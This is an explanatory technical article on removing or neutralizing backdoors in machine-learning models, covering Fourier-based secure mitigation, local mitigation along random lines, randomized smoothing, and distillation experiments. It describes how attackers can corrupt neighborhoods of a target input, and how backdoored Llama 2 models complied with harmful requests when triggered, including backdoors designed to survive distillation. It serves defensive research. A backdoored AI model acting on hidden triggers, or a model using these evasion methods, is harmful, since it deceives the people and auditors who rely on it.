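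Christiano and colleagues consider finding a natural class that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn a central challenge. Decision trees nearly meet this challenge. A function that depends on only about log n of its input bits fits in a polynomial-size tree, and according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn even these functions under certain average-case hardness assumptions. But that result rules out learners that must work for every distribution, whereas the depth test works only for the uniform one, so the two results together don't provide the example that Christiano and colleagues want.

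Their own candidate is the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. If n doubles, the depth may grow by only a fixed number of gates. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size formulas.

Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn this class if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. The discrete cube root of y is the number below N whose cube leaves remainder y when divided by N, where N is the product of two secret primes that each leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. With N = 55, the cube root of 13 is 7, because 7 cubed is 343, which leaves remainder 13. For large N, cubing is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it without the primes.

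Anyone can therefore produce training examples by cubing random numbers and recording each cube with its root. An algorithm that learned to predict the bits of the root from these examples could compute cube roots, contrary to the assumption. Yet someone who knows the primes can build a logarithmic-depth circuit that computes these bits, provided its input includes some precomputed powers of the cube.

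Unlike an ordinary PAC learner, a defender can run the suspect model on inputs of its choice, but this advantage may not be enough to make learning possible. The survey describes a result by Angluin and Kharitonov about encryption that stays secure against attackers who can have messages of their choice decrypted. If such encryption exists, its decryption functions are hard to learn even for an algorithm that can choose its own inputs.

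Learning alone therefore seems unlikely to protect all logarithmic-depth circuits, so a successful defense would probably have to be mechanistic. The impossibility proof for general circuits doesn't settle the question, because Eve's obfuscated models would have to fit within logarithmic depth. The 1986 pseudorandom function is already too deep, because it applies its generator n times in a row. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer or a proof of the conjecture about pseudorandom functions.

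## How can a backdoor be removed without being found?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues credit their hand-washing comparison to Or Zamir, who helped construct the undetectable backdoors of 2022. Their method of cleaning a model draws on 1980s research into programs that correct their own mistakes. The defender asks the suspect model many random questions and combines the answers so that a small share of wrong ones hardly matters, without ever looking for the wrong ones.

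### Correcting a faulty adding program

Suppose a program P is meant to add and subtract whole numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n. On 15% of its inputs, scattered at random, it gives an arbitrary wrong answer. To add x and y more reliably, a second program picks a random number u and calls P three times, to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two results. If all three answers are right, u cancels out and the final result is x + y.

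With n = 100, the right answer to 37 + 85 is 22. If P gets this sum wrong, running it again won't help, because it will return the same wrong answer. With u = 50, the second program instead uses P to compute 37 + 50, 85 − 50 and 87 + 35. With u = 91, it uses P to compute 37 + 91, 85 − 91 and 28 + 94. Both runs should end in 22, and neither uses P to add 37 and 85.

All three calls succeed in only about 61% of runs, so a single run is less reliable than P is on a typical sum. Repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common answer improves reliability. If n is large, 201 runs reduce the chance of a wrong result to less than 0.1%. For s runs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the error as e^(−Ω(s)) + e^(−Ω(n)), where Ω omits a constant factor. The first term covers unlucky choices of u, and the second covers the chance that P's errors cluster on the calls used for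 this sum.

This method works only because the errors are scattered at random. The last call always adds two numbers that sum to x + y. For n = 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible additions have the answer 22, so an attacker could corrupt that 1% and make the second program fail on 37 + 85 every time.

The defense withstands an attacker only if each question is equally likely to be any input. Suppose a program is meant to multiply its input by a fixed number k, again modulo n. To find kx, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for k(x + u) and ku, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Whatever x is, x + u and u are each equally likely to be any number. An attacker who has corrupted 15% of the inputs can therefore spoil at most 30% of the runs, even if the attacker chose x and knows the method. Theorists call this property random self-reducibility, which means that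 anyone can compute the answer on any input from answers on random inputs.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. This method lacks this property because the copies all lie close to the input under attack. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that Eve could corrupt the whole neighborhood of that input without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

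### What counts as a clean model

A sum has one right answer, but many different models could screen tax filings acceptably, so secure mitigation asks only for a model that behaves like a canonical one. Each task, meaning a distribution of inputs with their true labels, has one fixed distribution of canonical models. For every suspect model with an error rate of at most ε₀, the mitigator's output must then meet two conditions:

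- **Security:** the output's distribution is within a negligible total variation distance of the canonical distribution.
- **Accuracy:** the output's error rate is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

"Negligible" refers here to a security parameter s, which the defender can raise by doing more work.

Suppose canonical models would flag a filing by one of Eve's friends 97% of the time. The cleaned model must then flag it with almost exactly the same probability, whichever accurate model Eve supplied, even one that always passes her friend. A mitigator that searches for a backdoor and returns Eve's model unchanged when it finds none fails this definition, because its output depends on which model she supplied.

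This amounts to safety only if the defender would accept a model drawn from the canonical distribution, which might be the output of the defender's own honest training or a random choice among all sufficiently accurate models. The measure of closeness must also cover everything the defender cares about. Total variation distance does, because it limits how well any test can tell the cleaned model from one drawn from the canonical distribution.

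Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their argument to the one for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. A person can safely contribute data if the published result would be almost the same without it. Similarly, the IRS can safely start from Eve's model if the cleaned model would be almost the same whatever she had hidden in the original.

### What the IRS can check and what it must trust

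Mitigation works only if the suspect model is accurate. The IRS can check this by testing the model on randomly chosen, correctly labeled filings, and the number of filings needed is proportional to 1/ε₀². The test can safely miss very rare misbehavior, because mitigation still works despite any misbehavior that keeps the error rate below ε₀.

The IRS must also assume that the true labels follow a suitable kind of pattern. This assumption is about tax fraud, which Eve does not control, rather than about her model. If it is false, the security guarantee fails. For some patterns, a few labeled examples may be enough to test the assumption. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also suggest that one might sometimes prove that a cleaned model could be accurate only if the labels had the right pattern. In general, though, they treat the pattern as something the defender has to trust.

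### Breaking a rule into parities

The paper's global mitigator handles inputs made of n bits, such as a form with n yes-or-no questions. It assumes that all 2ⁿ ways of filling in the form are equally likely. This assumption fails for real tax forms because people's answers are correlated.

We write "yes" as −1 and "no" as 1, and likewise "flag" as −1 and "pass" as 1. For a set S of questions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the answers to those questions, so it is 1 if an even number of the answers are "yes" and −1 otherwise. For the empty set it is always 1.

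The Fourier coefficient of a function f for the set S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs, where χ_S is the parity on S. These coefficients determine f, because f(x) is the sum of f̂(S)·χ_S(x) over all sets S. If f takes only the values 1 and −1, then f̂(S) is the share of inputs on which f agrees with χ_S minus the share on which they disagree, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

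Suppose the true rule flags a filing exactly when the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both "yes". This is the AND of two bits, and it expands to

AND(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

Two yeses give ½ − ½ − ½ − ½ = −1, and every other combination gives 1. A form with 100 questions has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, and all but these four are zero.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size, so AND is ½-heavy. The gap between zero and τ protects the defender. Changing the answer on one input changes f(x)·χ_S(x) by 2 on that input, so whichever 1% of inputs Eve corrupts, each coefficient moves by at most 0.02. AND's four large coefficients are still at least 0.48 in size, and all the others are at most 0.02.

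For example, Eve might pass every filing that answers "yes" to all of questions 1 to 7. This changes the right answer on one filing in 128, or about 0.8%. The coefficient for each set of questions drawn from those seven moves by 1/64, or about 0.016. The backdoor therefore slightly changes the four large coefficients and adds 124 small ones.

### Searching for the large coefficients

No defender could compute 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients one at a time. An algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 finds the large ones in polynomial time, and a common version works by elimination:

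1. Put all sets of questions into one group.
2. Split the group into the sets that include question 1 and the sets that don't.
3. Estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each new group, and discard any group whose sum is too small to include a large coefficient.
4. Split the remaining groups by question 2, then question 3 and so on, until each group contains a single set.

In the AND example, the squared coefficients in a group that contains one of the four large coefficients sum to at least 0.48², or about 0.23. The squares of all the changes Eve makes add up to four times the share of inputs she corrupts, so the sum for any other group is at most 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.1, at most four groups remain after each round. The defender then needs fewer than 800 estimates for a form with 100 questions.

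To estimate a group's sum, the defender runs the model on pairs of inputs. The two inputs in a pair have independent random answers to the questions already used for splitting and the same random answers to the rest. For each pair, the defender multiplies the model's two outputs together, then multiplies the result by each input's parity over the already split questions that the group includes. The average of these products approximates the sum.

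The estimates depend on the defender being able to choose which filings to run Eve's model on. The first round requires two filings that agree on the last 99 answers. Two random filings would almost never do so, but the defender can construct such a pair. Each filing in the pair is still uniformly random on its own, so Eve can't make the search land on corrupted inputs more often than it would by chance.

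### Measuring the coefficients again

The search produces the same list of sets for every sufficiently accurate model, but the sizes of the coefficients in Eve's model still reflect her changes. The mitigator therefore discards those sizes and re-estimates the coefficient for each listed set S by averaging y·χ_S(x) over trusted labeled filings, where y is the true label. The cleaned model multiplies each listed parity by its new coefficient, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total.

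| Set of questions | True rule | Eve's model | Cleaned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.516 | About 0.5 |
| Question 1 | 0.5 | 0.484 | About 0.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.484 | About 0.5 |
| Questions 1 and 2 | −0.5 | −0.484 | About −0.5 |
| 124 other sets from questions 1 to 7 | 0 | 0.016 or −0.016 | 0 |
| All remaining sets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 labeled filings, the new coefficients would typically be within about 0.01 of the true ones. The cleaned model would then classify every filing correctly, including those of Eve's customers. In this small example, keeping her values for the four listed coefficients would have given the same answers. With a longer list, keeping her values would leave her some influence, because small changes could add up and push a close total across zero.

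The mitigator is provably secure because its cleaned model depends only on the list and the trusted examples. The list is almost always the same for every accurate model, and the examples come from nature. Eve can therefore influence the result only in the negligible fraction of cases where the search fails.

The general theorem also covers noisy labels, provided some τ-heavy function closely matches them. For yes-or-no answers, both that function and the suspect model must have an error rate of at most (τ/12)². Their coefficients then differ by at most τ/3, so those that should be zero stay below the search's cutoff and the rest stay above it. For AND, this limit is only about 0.17%. The example can allow 1% because its labels follow the rule exactly and the direct calculation gives a tighter bound than the theorem's.

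This technique cannot avoid some limit of this kind. Suppose the true function predicts numbers and has two coefficients of size τ. Deleting either one produces a mean squared error of τ². If the rules allowed that much error, Eve could delete either one, and the search would not find the deleted coefficient, so the cleaned model would depend on her choice. A similar problem could arise if the true function were not τ-heavy and had a coefficient close to the cutoff, since Eve could nudge it to either side.

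### When removal is cheaper than learning

A defender who knew the rule was an AND of two questions wouldn't need Eve's model. With 100 questions there are only 4,950 pairs, so the defender could test each one against labeled filings. Mitigation becomes more useful when the rule depends on more questions.

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. If n is 1,000 and k is 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of relevant bits. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) gives the running time of the best known algorithm for uniformly random examples as roughly n^(0.6k), which is 10¹⁸ in this case. Finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k remains a major open problem. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a learner that can choose its own inputs needs time polynomial only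 in n and 2ᵏ, where 2ᵏ is 1,024 in this example.

The defender can choose which inputs to give Eve's model, although Eve may have corrupted the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that choosing inputs still helps when the true rule has degree log₂ n. A function's degree is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. Juntas on log₂ n bits and decision trees of depth log₂ n both have degree at most log₂ n. Every yes-or-no function of degree d is 2^(1−d)-heavy, so these functions are 2/n-heavy and the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The standard method of learning them from random examples takes time n^(log n), and theorists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, even for juntas.

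Eve's model saves the learner computation rather than labeled data. With unlimited time, a learner could find a ten-question rule to within 1% error from fewer than 100,000 labeled filings. Eve's model gives it a fast way to search through all the sets of ten questions, which it otherwise lacks.

The theorem requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate. For n = 1,000, the model can err on only about one filing in 36 million. If the true labels follow the rule exactly, the direct calculation from the AND example relaxes this limit to about one in 3,000. The model in the tax story is 90% accurate, which falls far short of both limits.

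The comparison also depends on how hard learning is. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) gives new evidence that it is hard, based on a standard cryptographic assumption about learning with errors (LWE). The assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish many linear equations with small random errors from equations whose right-hand sides are completely random. If this holds even for algorithms that run in somewhat less than exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log n bits for every input distribution. The strongest version of the assumption rules out almost any improvement on the known n^(O(log n)) methods.

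Vardi's proof turns the decryption of a secret message into a junta. It expands each encrypted message into large tables of partial results, arranged so that anyone with the key needs to read only a few entries. An algorithm that learned this junta from examples would break the encryption. But these tables are very different from uniformly random bits, and Vardi lists the uniform case as open. The mitigator works only for uniform inputs, so its advantage over learning still rests on a conjecture.

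A defender might prefer to test whether its inputs are uniformly distributed instead of trusting that they are. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) suggests that this could be slow. It considers learners that can choose their own inputs but must test their assumption about the input distribution. When there may be no junta that fits the labels exactly, such learners need time n^(Ω(k)) to get within a constant factor of the best k-junta's error, assuming that finding a small parity in noisy data is as hard as theorists believe. A defender that has to run the test could therefore lose the speed it gained from choosing its inputs.

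### Where removal gains nothing

No mitigator can offer a speed advantage for every distribution of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from Vitaly Feldman's 2009 theorem about agnostic learners, which must do nearly as well as the best function in a class even when no function in the class fits the labels exactly. Feldman showed that if such a learner has to work for every distribution, letting it choose its own inputs makes it essentially no faster.

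The proof replaces the real input distribution with one that covers only a large random sample of labeled examples. If the learner queries an input in the sample, it receives that input's label. Any other query can get an arbitrary answer, because inputs outside the sample have probability zero under the new distribution. The learner works for every distribution, so it must succeed on this one. If the sample is large enough for the VC dimension of the class, a model that does well on the sample also does well on the real distribution.

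This limits mitigation because Eve might be honest. If her model always gives the true label, a mitigator that queries it is a learner that can choose its inputs. A mitigator that worked for every distribution would therefore be no faster in general than a learner that uses random examples. The argument doesn't apply to a mitigator that works only for uniform inputs, because a sample of a million forms is very different from the uniform distribution over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms.

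Parities show how much the uniform case can differ. Suppose each label is the parity of an unknown set of bits, with a small share of the labels flipped at random. Cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can find the set from random examples, a problem called learning parity with noise. But the function has one Fourier coefficient close to 1 and no other large ones, so the Goldreich–Levin search, which can query the function on inputs it chooses, finds the set quickly.

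Uniform inputs don't help if the labels have no pattern. Suppose the true labels are independent coin tosses, one for each of the 2ⁿ inputs. Knowing one label then doesn't help predict any other, so a mitigator can do no better than record the answers it has seen and guess the rest. If it uses k labeled examples and q queries, a learner can match it with about 2(k + q) labeled examples, provided k and q are each at most a quarter of all inputs. The factor of two allows for repeats among the random examples. With 20-bit inputs, for example, a learner needs at most about 400,000 examples to match a mitigator that uses 100,000 examples and 100,000 queries.

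Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues state this result informally, with a proof sketch. It holds even if Eve's model is perfectly honest and the mitigator only has to be accurate. It counts examples and queries equally, although the IRS has to audit a filing to label it and only has to run the model once to make a query. Copying Eve's answers would take less work, but it would also copy any wrong answers she had planted.

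The bound applies to defenders with black-box access. Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for efficient defenders who can read the model's code, but their proof relies on obfuscation. Access to the code might still help for more structured functions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether a defender could remove more backdoors by using the model's parameters or by knowing that it is a neural network of a certain design.

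Besides labels with a short list of large Fourier coefficients, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that mitigation works for linear and polynomial functions of real numbers, where the defender can clean one answer at a time. They ask whether broader patterns that allow mitigation are common in real data. The final version of their paper was published in June 2025, and no theoretical extension to new kinds of labels appears to have followed by December 2026. For language models, Li and Kim (2026) report in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* that existing methods typically require knowledge of the trigger, a clean model for comparison or aggressive further training. The Fourier method needs none of these, but nobody has shown that the right answers to a language model's prompts have anything like a short list of large coefficients.

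## Can one answer be made safe without cleaning the whole model?

The Fourier method has to build a whole clean model before the IRS can judge a single filing. A local mitigator produces an answer for just that filing by combining the suspect model's answers on several other inputs. Its safety depends on how it chooses those inputs.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a defense that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, which is a form of randomized smoothing. The defense adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of the input's n numbers. The answers are scores between −1 and 1.

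If two inputs are a distance D apart, their averaged scores differ by at most about 3.84·D/σ. So if σ is 16 times the size of the change Eve's trigger makes to the input, the trigger moves the averaged score by less than a quarter of a point. This holds for any model, whatever backdoor it contains.

The theorem shows that smoothing also preserves accuracy, assuming that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√n, which is 0.1 when n = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The theorem requires the true scores to be smooth, although Christiano and colleagues describe the result as applying only to smooth models.

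Since stability needs no assumption, the IRS can smooth Eve's model first and then measure its accuracy on labeled filings. Smoothing also takes little computation, because about 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the averaged score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however many numbers the input contains.

In practice, smoothing usually works well only if the network was trained on noisy data. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes fixing this for an already trained network by putting a separately trained noise remover in front of it.

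The defender also has to guess how large the triggers are. If Eve knows σ, she can use larger changes, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that a modified signature backdoor could survive noise much smaller than the changes it makes. The IRS could respond with more noise, but too much would make the model useless on honest filings.

### Corrupting a whole neighborhood

Smoothing limits what Eve can gain from a small change to a filing. It doesn't protect a filing that she targets without changing it, such as one from a person on her secret list. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that she can corrupt the whole neighborhood of that filing.

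In high dimensions, corrupting the region around a target barely affects accuracy. Suppose filings consist of 100 numbers and are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, with the target at the center. Noise with σ = 0.05 moves a filing by about 0.5. Eve can corrupt everything within 0.6 of the target, which covers more than 99% of the noisy copies but only 0.6¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, less than one part in 10²². The 2022 theorem still holds, because the smoothed model is accurate on average and gives similar answers to similar filings, even though its answers around the target are all wrong.

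Other researchers have added randomness to training as well. *RAB* (2020) smooths over many classifiers trained on noisy data. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) showed that such guarantees are possible in theory but reported additive noise had limited effectiveness. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomized training with smoothing at run time and tests the combination on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets. All these methods require the defender to control training, but the IRS has handed that control to Eve.

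### Asking along a line

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query points that are each distributed like an ordinary input, so Eve can't concentrate her corruption where the defender will look. They start with tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. For example, the IRS might want to predict how much a filer owes.

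Following the self-correcting programs of the 1980s, the defender could find the answer on an input x* by picking a random input u and adding the model's answers on u and x* − u. If the function has no constant term, the two true answers add up to the right one. This works for remainders modulo n because they wrap around, which makes x* − u as random as u. But ordinary quantities don't wrap around. In the 100-dimensional ball, if x* lies halfway between the center and the surface, x* − u falls outside the ball about 99% of the time. The IRS has no evidence that the model is accurate there. Even when x* − u falls inside, its distribution depends on x*, so Eve can corrupt the places where it is likely to land.

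The replacement works in any bounded convex region, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the region's edge, and call its length t.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this line so that its distance from x* is at most r with probability (r/t)ⁿ.

x and x′ are each uniformly distributed over the region when considered on their own. If Eve has corrupted 1% of inputs, each query has a 1% chance of being a corrupted input, wherever x* is.

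Choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put far too many queries near x*. Suppose x* is the center of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A uniform choice would land within distance ½ of the center half the time, but the inner ball of radius r contains only rⁿ of the volume, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for r = ½ and n = 100. Eve could corrupt this inner ball with almost no loss of accuracy and spoil half of the second queries.

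Lines from x* that point in nearly the same direction form a thin cone. The cone widens away from x*, so its far end contains more of the region's points, and it is a mistake to treat the line as equally wide everywhere. For n = 100, half the points in the unit ball are more than 0.993 from the center.

### The cost of reading from far away

The defender now has two readings on a line and wants the value at its starting point. Suppose the readings are at distances 0.9 and 1.0 from x*. If the function is linear, its value at distance 0 is

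10 × (reading at 0.9) − 9 × (reading at 1.0).

For example, if the true values are 68 and 70, the answer is 680 − 630 = 50. If each reading can be wrong by up to e, the answer can be wrong by up to 10e + 9e = 19e. If both readings were 69, the answer would be 69, which is off by 19 although each reading is off by only 1. If both readings were too high by 1, the answer would also be too high by only 1.

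In high dimensions the readings are usually closer together, so small errors are amplified more. For n = 100 and x* at the center of the ball, a typical pair might lie at distances 0.986 and 0.997. The weights are then about 92 and −91, so an error of e in each reading can become an error of about 182e. This amplification grows in proportion to n.

Eve may also have given wildly wrong answers on a few inputs. The defender therefore repeats the procedure with new random lines and takes the median of the estimates. The median stays within the tolerated error as long as more than half of the estimates do, whereas a single estimate of a trillion dollars could ruin an average.

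Before taking the median, the defender discards pairs of points that are too close together (those with weights above about 4n). At least one pair in eight should survive. The surviving pairs could include more than their share of corrupted points, but the proof shows that at most 32% of their estimates are spoiled if both the linear function and Eve's model are accurate on 99% of inputs.

The resulting theorem covers inputs spread evenly over a convex region inside a ball of radius 1. For a tolerated error δ, both the linear function and Eve's model must be within δ/(20n) of the true answers on at least 99% of inputs. The defender's answer on any x*, including one that Eve chose, is then within δ of the linear function's answer, except with probability at most 4e^(−s). The defender makes 640·s queries and needs no labeled examples. With s = 10, 6,400 queries limit the chance of failure to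 about 0.02%, whatever the dimension n. Learning the linear function from scratch would require labeled examples in proportion to n.

The accuracy requirement is strict. To guarantee an answer within $1,000 when n = 100, Eve's model and the linear function must each be within 50 cents of the true amount on 99% of filings.

### What Eve can still influence

The secure mitigation in the previous section made the cleaned model almost indistinguishable from a canonical one. This local version guarantees only that each answer is within δ of the canonical answer, here given by the linear function. Eve can decide where the answer falls within that margin. If the IRS tolerates errors of $1,000, she could lower all her customers' estimated bills by nearly that much.

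The defender can reduce this influence by adding a random offset to the answer, then rounding down to a multiple of, say, 10δ. Two answers less than δ apart usually round to the same number, so Eve changes the result at most about 10% of the time. However, the possible error rises to 11δ.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give an unbiased version, in which the average answer on every input exactly equals the linear function's answer. Eve can still change how much the answers vary, but not their average. This version allows Eve's model to be malicious, but it needs labeled examples and a further assumption about the true labels. They must equal a linear function plus small random noise that is independent of the input and equally likely to be positive or negative.

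For each line, the defender uses the true label at x and Eve's answer at x′, so only Eve's error at x′ biases the estimate. To correct for this bias, the defender measures Eve's error at a labeled point on another line, scales it by the matching weight and subtracts the result from the estimate. The bias and the correction are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

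Taking the bias and the correction from the same line might not work. Suppose the pair (bias, correction) is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Each is then −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the bias minus the correction is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest.

Finally, the defender divides the corrected estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The usual method, which averages each batch and then takes the median of the averages, would fail if a third of the estimates were corrupted, because even with two estimates per batch, five ninths of the batches would contain a corrupted one.

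For sufficiently large n, with about √n·ln n labeled examples, the error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the chance of missing the stated precision drops below 100% only when the defender has more than 10¹⁷ labeled examples. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Curved functions

The same idea works for polynomials. A polynomial's degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats. Along a line, it becomes a polynomial in one variable, which is determined by its values at d + 1 points. The defender queries d + 1 points on each line through x*, fits a curve to the answers, and evaluates it at x*. Repeating this on s lines and taking the median requires s(d + 1) queries and again no labeled examples.

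The error now grows by a factor of n^O(d), with an exponent proportional to the degree d. The table shows the guarantees for n = 100. The guarantee for degree 1 comes from the separate linear theorem.

| Degree | Coefficients to learn from scratch | Queries per line | How many times smaller the model's error must be than the tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 3 | About 4 billion |
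| 3 | 176,851 | 4 | About 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The saving over learning grows with the degree, but the required accuracy soon becomes impractical. For degree 3, it approaches the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, about 16 significant digits.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the defender must recover the true polynomial. They compare a function that is zero everywhere with (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center of the ball and d is even. The functions differ by 1 at the center, but almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, where the second function is also close to zero. For n = 10,000 and d = 4, they differ by less than 1/10,000 on all but about one input in 7 × 10²¹. If Eve supplies a model that always answers zero, the defender can't tell from its answers which function is true.

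### How close are real tasks to these conditions?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't measure how close the labels in any practical task are to a linear or low-degree function. For the linear case, they cite a 2018 method by Kong and Valiant that can test this from a few labeled examples under certain assumptions, so a defender could check some tasks before relying on the theorem.

Many familiar tasks seem far from meeting the conditions. A photograph's label is a category, which can change abruptly between similar pictures. Ordinary photographs also don't evenly fill a convex region, since averaging two of them produces what looks like a double exposure. Numerical predictions, such as prices or amounts owed, are a better fit, but they would still have to follow the formula almost perfectly on almost every input. If a linear formula fits that well, the IRS could learn it from little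 more than n labeled filings. The linear mitigator is therefore most useful when labels are very expensive and someone has already built an extremely accurate model.

The paper contains no experiments, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of the line method on a trained network. Researchers are trying other ways to neutralize backdoors in deep networks at run time. For example, *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses directions in a network's internal representations.

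Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues suggest making their approach more practical by finding other ways to replace one question with random ones, either by looking for broader kinds of labels or by using the suspect model's design and parameters.

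## Does training a new model on the suspect model's answers remove the backdoor?

In distillation, the defender runs the suspect model, called the teacher, on ordinary inputs and trains a new model, the student, on its answers. Unlike the line method, distillation doesn't need labels that follow a formula almost exactly. The voting defense against random triggers uses distillation many times, but a defender can also distill once and use the student instead of the suspect model.

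A set of 10,000 random filings will probably miss a backdoor that affects one filing in a million. This rarity makes the backdoor hard to detect with an accuracy test, but it also makes the backdoor less likely to affect a new model trained on the suspect model's answers. If none of those answers are affected, they are identical to the clean model's, so the backdoor cannot influence the new model. If the backdoor affects a fraction ε of inputs, N random queries include an affected answer with probability at most Nε. For the digital signature backdoor of 2022, even carefully chosen queries almost never produce an affected answer.

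This argument assumes that the model returns only a label. A language model samples each answer from a probability distribution, and planting a backdoor may slightly shift the probabilities on every prompt. Let d be the average total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models' answers to an ordinary prompt. No test can distinguish the two models' sets of N sampled answers, or the students trained on them, with an advantage above Nd. If d is one in a million, this limit is 1% for 10,000 answers, but it reaches 100% for a million answers and so rules nothing out. The limit doesn't apply if the student learns from the teacher's exact probabilities, because a single prompt may then reveal a difference.

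### What the defender needs

The queries must not contain triggers, so the IRS can't reuse all of last year's filings if Eve's customers sent in some of them. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, produced strongly backdoored students from a clean teacher by tampering only with the images used as queries. Searching for informative queries can also teach the student the backdoor. *DHBE* (2023) explains that a defender can keep generating inputs on which the student and teacher disagree until the student matches the teacher everywhere, which, without some restraint, includes the backdoor.

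The student must not already have the backdoor. Starting from random weights ensures this, but the student then has to learn the whole task from scratch. Compared with training a new model without the suspect model's answers, the IRS saves the cost of auditing filings to label them, but it may save little computation. Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, so for them the saving on labels is also small.

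The defender also needs enough queries for the student to learn the task, but every extra query raises Nε or Nd. The student will also copy any misbehavior common enough to appear in its data. If Eve's model wrongly passes one filing in a hundred because the filer belongs to a favored group, 10,000 queries will include about 100 examples for the student to imitate. Distillation therefore does not meet Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' definition of secure mitigation. For labels without any pattern, no black-box method can meet it much more efficiently than learning from scratch.

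### Experiments on image classifiers

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, tested distillation against six kinds of backdoor, with 14 backdoored ResNet-18 networks for each. Each student began as a copy of the suspect network with about 20% of its weights replaced by random ones, mostly in the later layers. It then learned to match the suspect network's class probabilities on unlabeled images. The main test on CIFAR-10 used 2,500 images, compared with 50,000 labeled images in the dataset's full training set.

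The table shows averages over the six backdoors, along with the result for the backdoor that survived best.

| Images used as queries | Average trigger success | Highest trigger success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (suspect networks) | 97.2% | 100% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 9.9% | 91.6% |
| Traffic signs | 18.0% | 83.9% | 82.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet photos | 15.3% | 61.8% | 91.1% |
| A larger, more varied set of photos | 9.7% | 22.6% | 92.0% |

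The backdoor that survived the traffic-sign queries uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. Pang and colleagues suggest that the signs' simple circles and triangles may have activated it. If so, the queries contained something like a trigger, although nobody had added one. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images used as queries raised this backdoor's success rate from 9.9% to 16.7%, while the student's accuracy improved by about half a point.

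The student's design also affects how much of the backdoor survives. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports that students with a structure similar to the teacher's kept most of the backdoor under an existing distillation method. The paper's own method, designed to remove backdoors, still left more than 10%.

### Sampled answers and exact probabilities

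Most early backdoors for language models disappear in distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean copies of Llama 2 Chat 7B, using a public set of ordinary instructions. Each trigger was meant to make its model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the backdoored models complied with 10% to 93% of 300 such requests, but no distilled model complied with more than 5.7%. Without the trigger, the distilled models complied with 1.3% to 4.3%. The researchers say the backdoors didn't transfer because the trigger words were rare, appearing in only about 1% of the instructions.

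These students did not reliably acquire the backdoors, even though they learned from the teachers' probabilities, which carry more information than answers alone. But when De Muri and colleagues designed backdoors to survive distillation, the triggers worked on students up to about 60% of the time in their main tests, although the complete trigger rarely appeared in the queries. In another test, a backdoor that switches a model's answers to French passed from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, a model from a different company, so an unrelated starting point does not always protect the student. The trigger worked on the student 69% of the time, and the student answered in French only 3% of the time without it.

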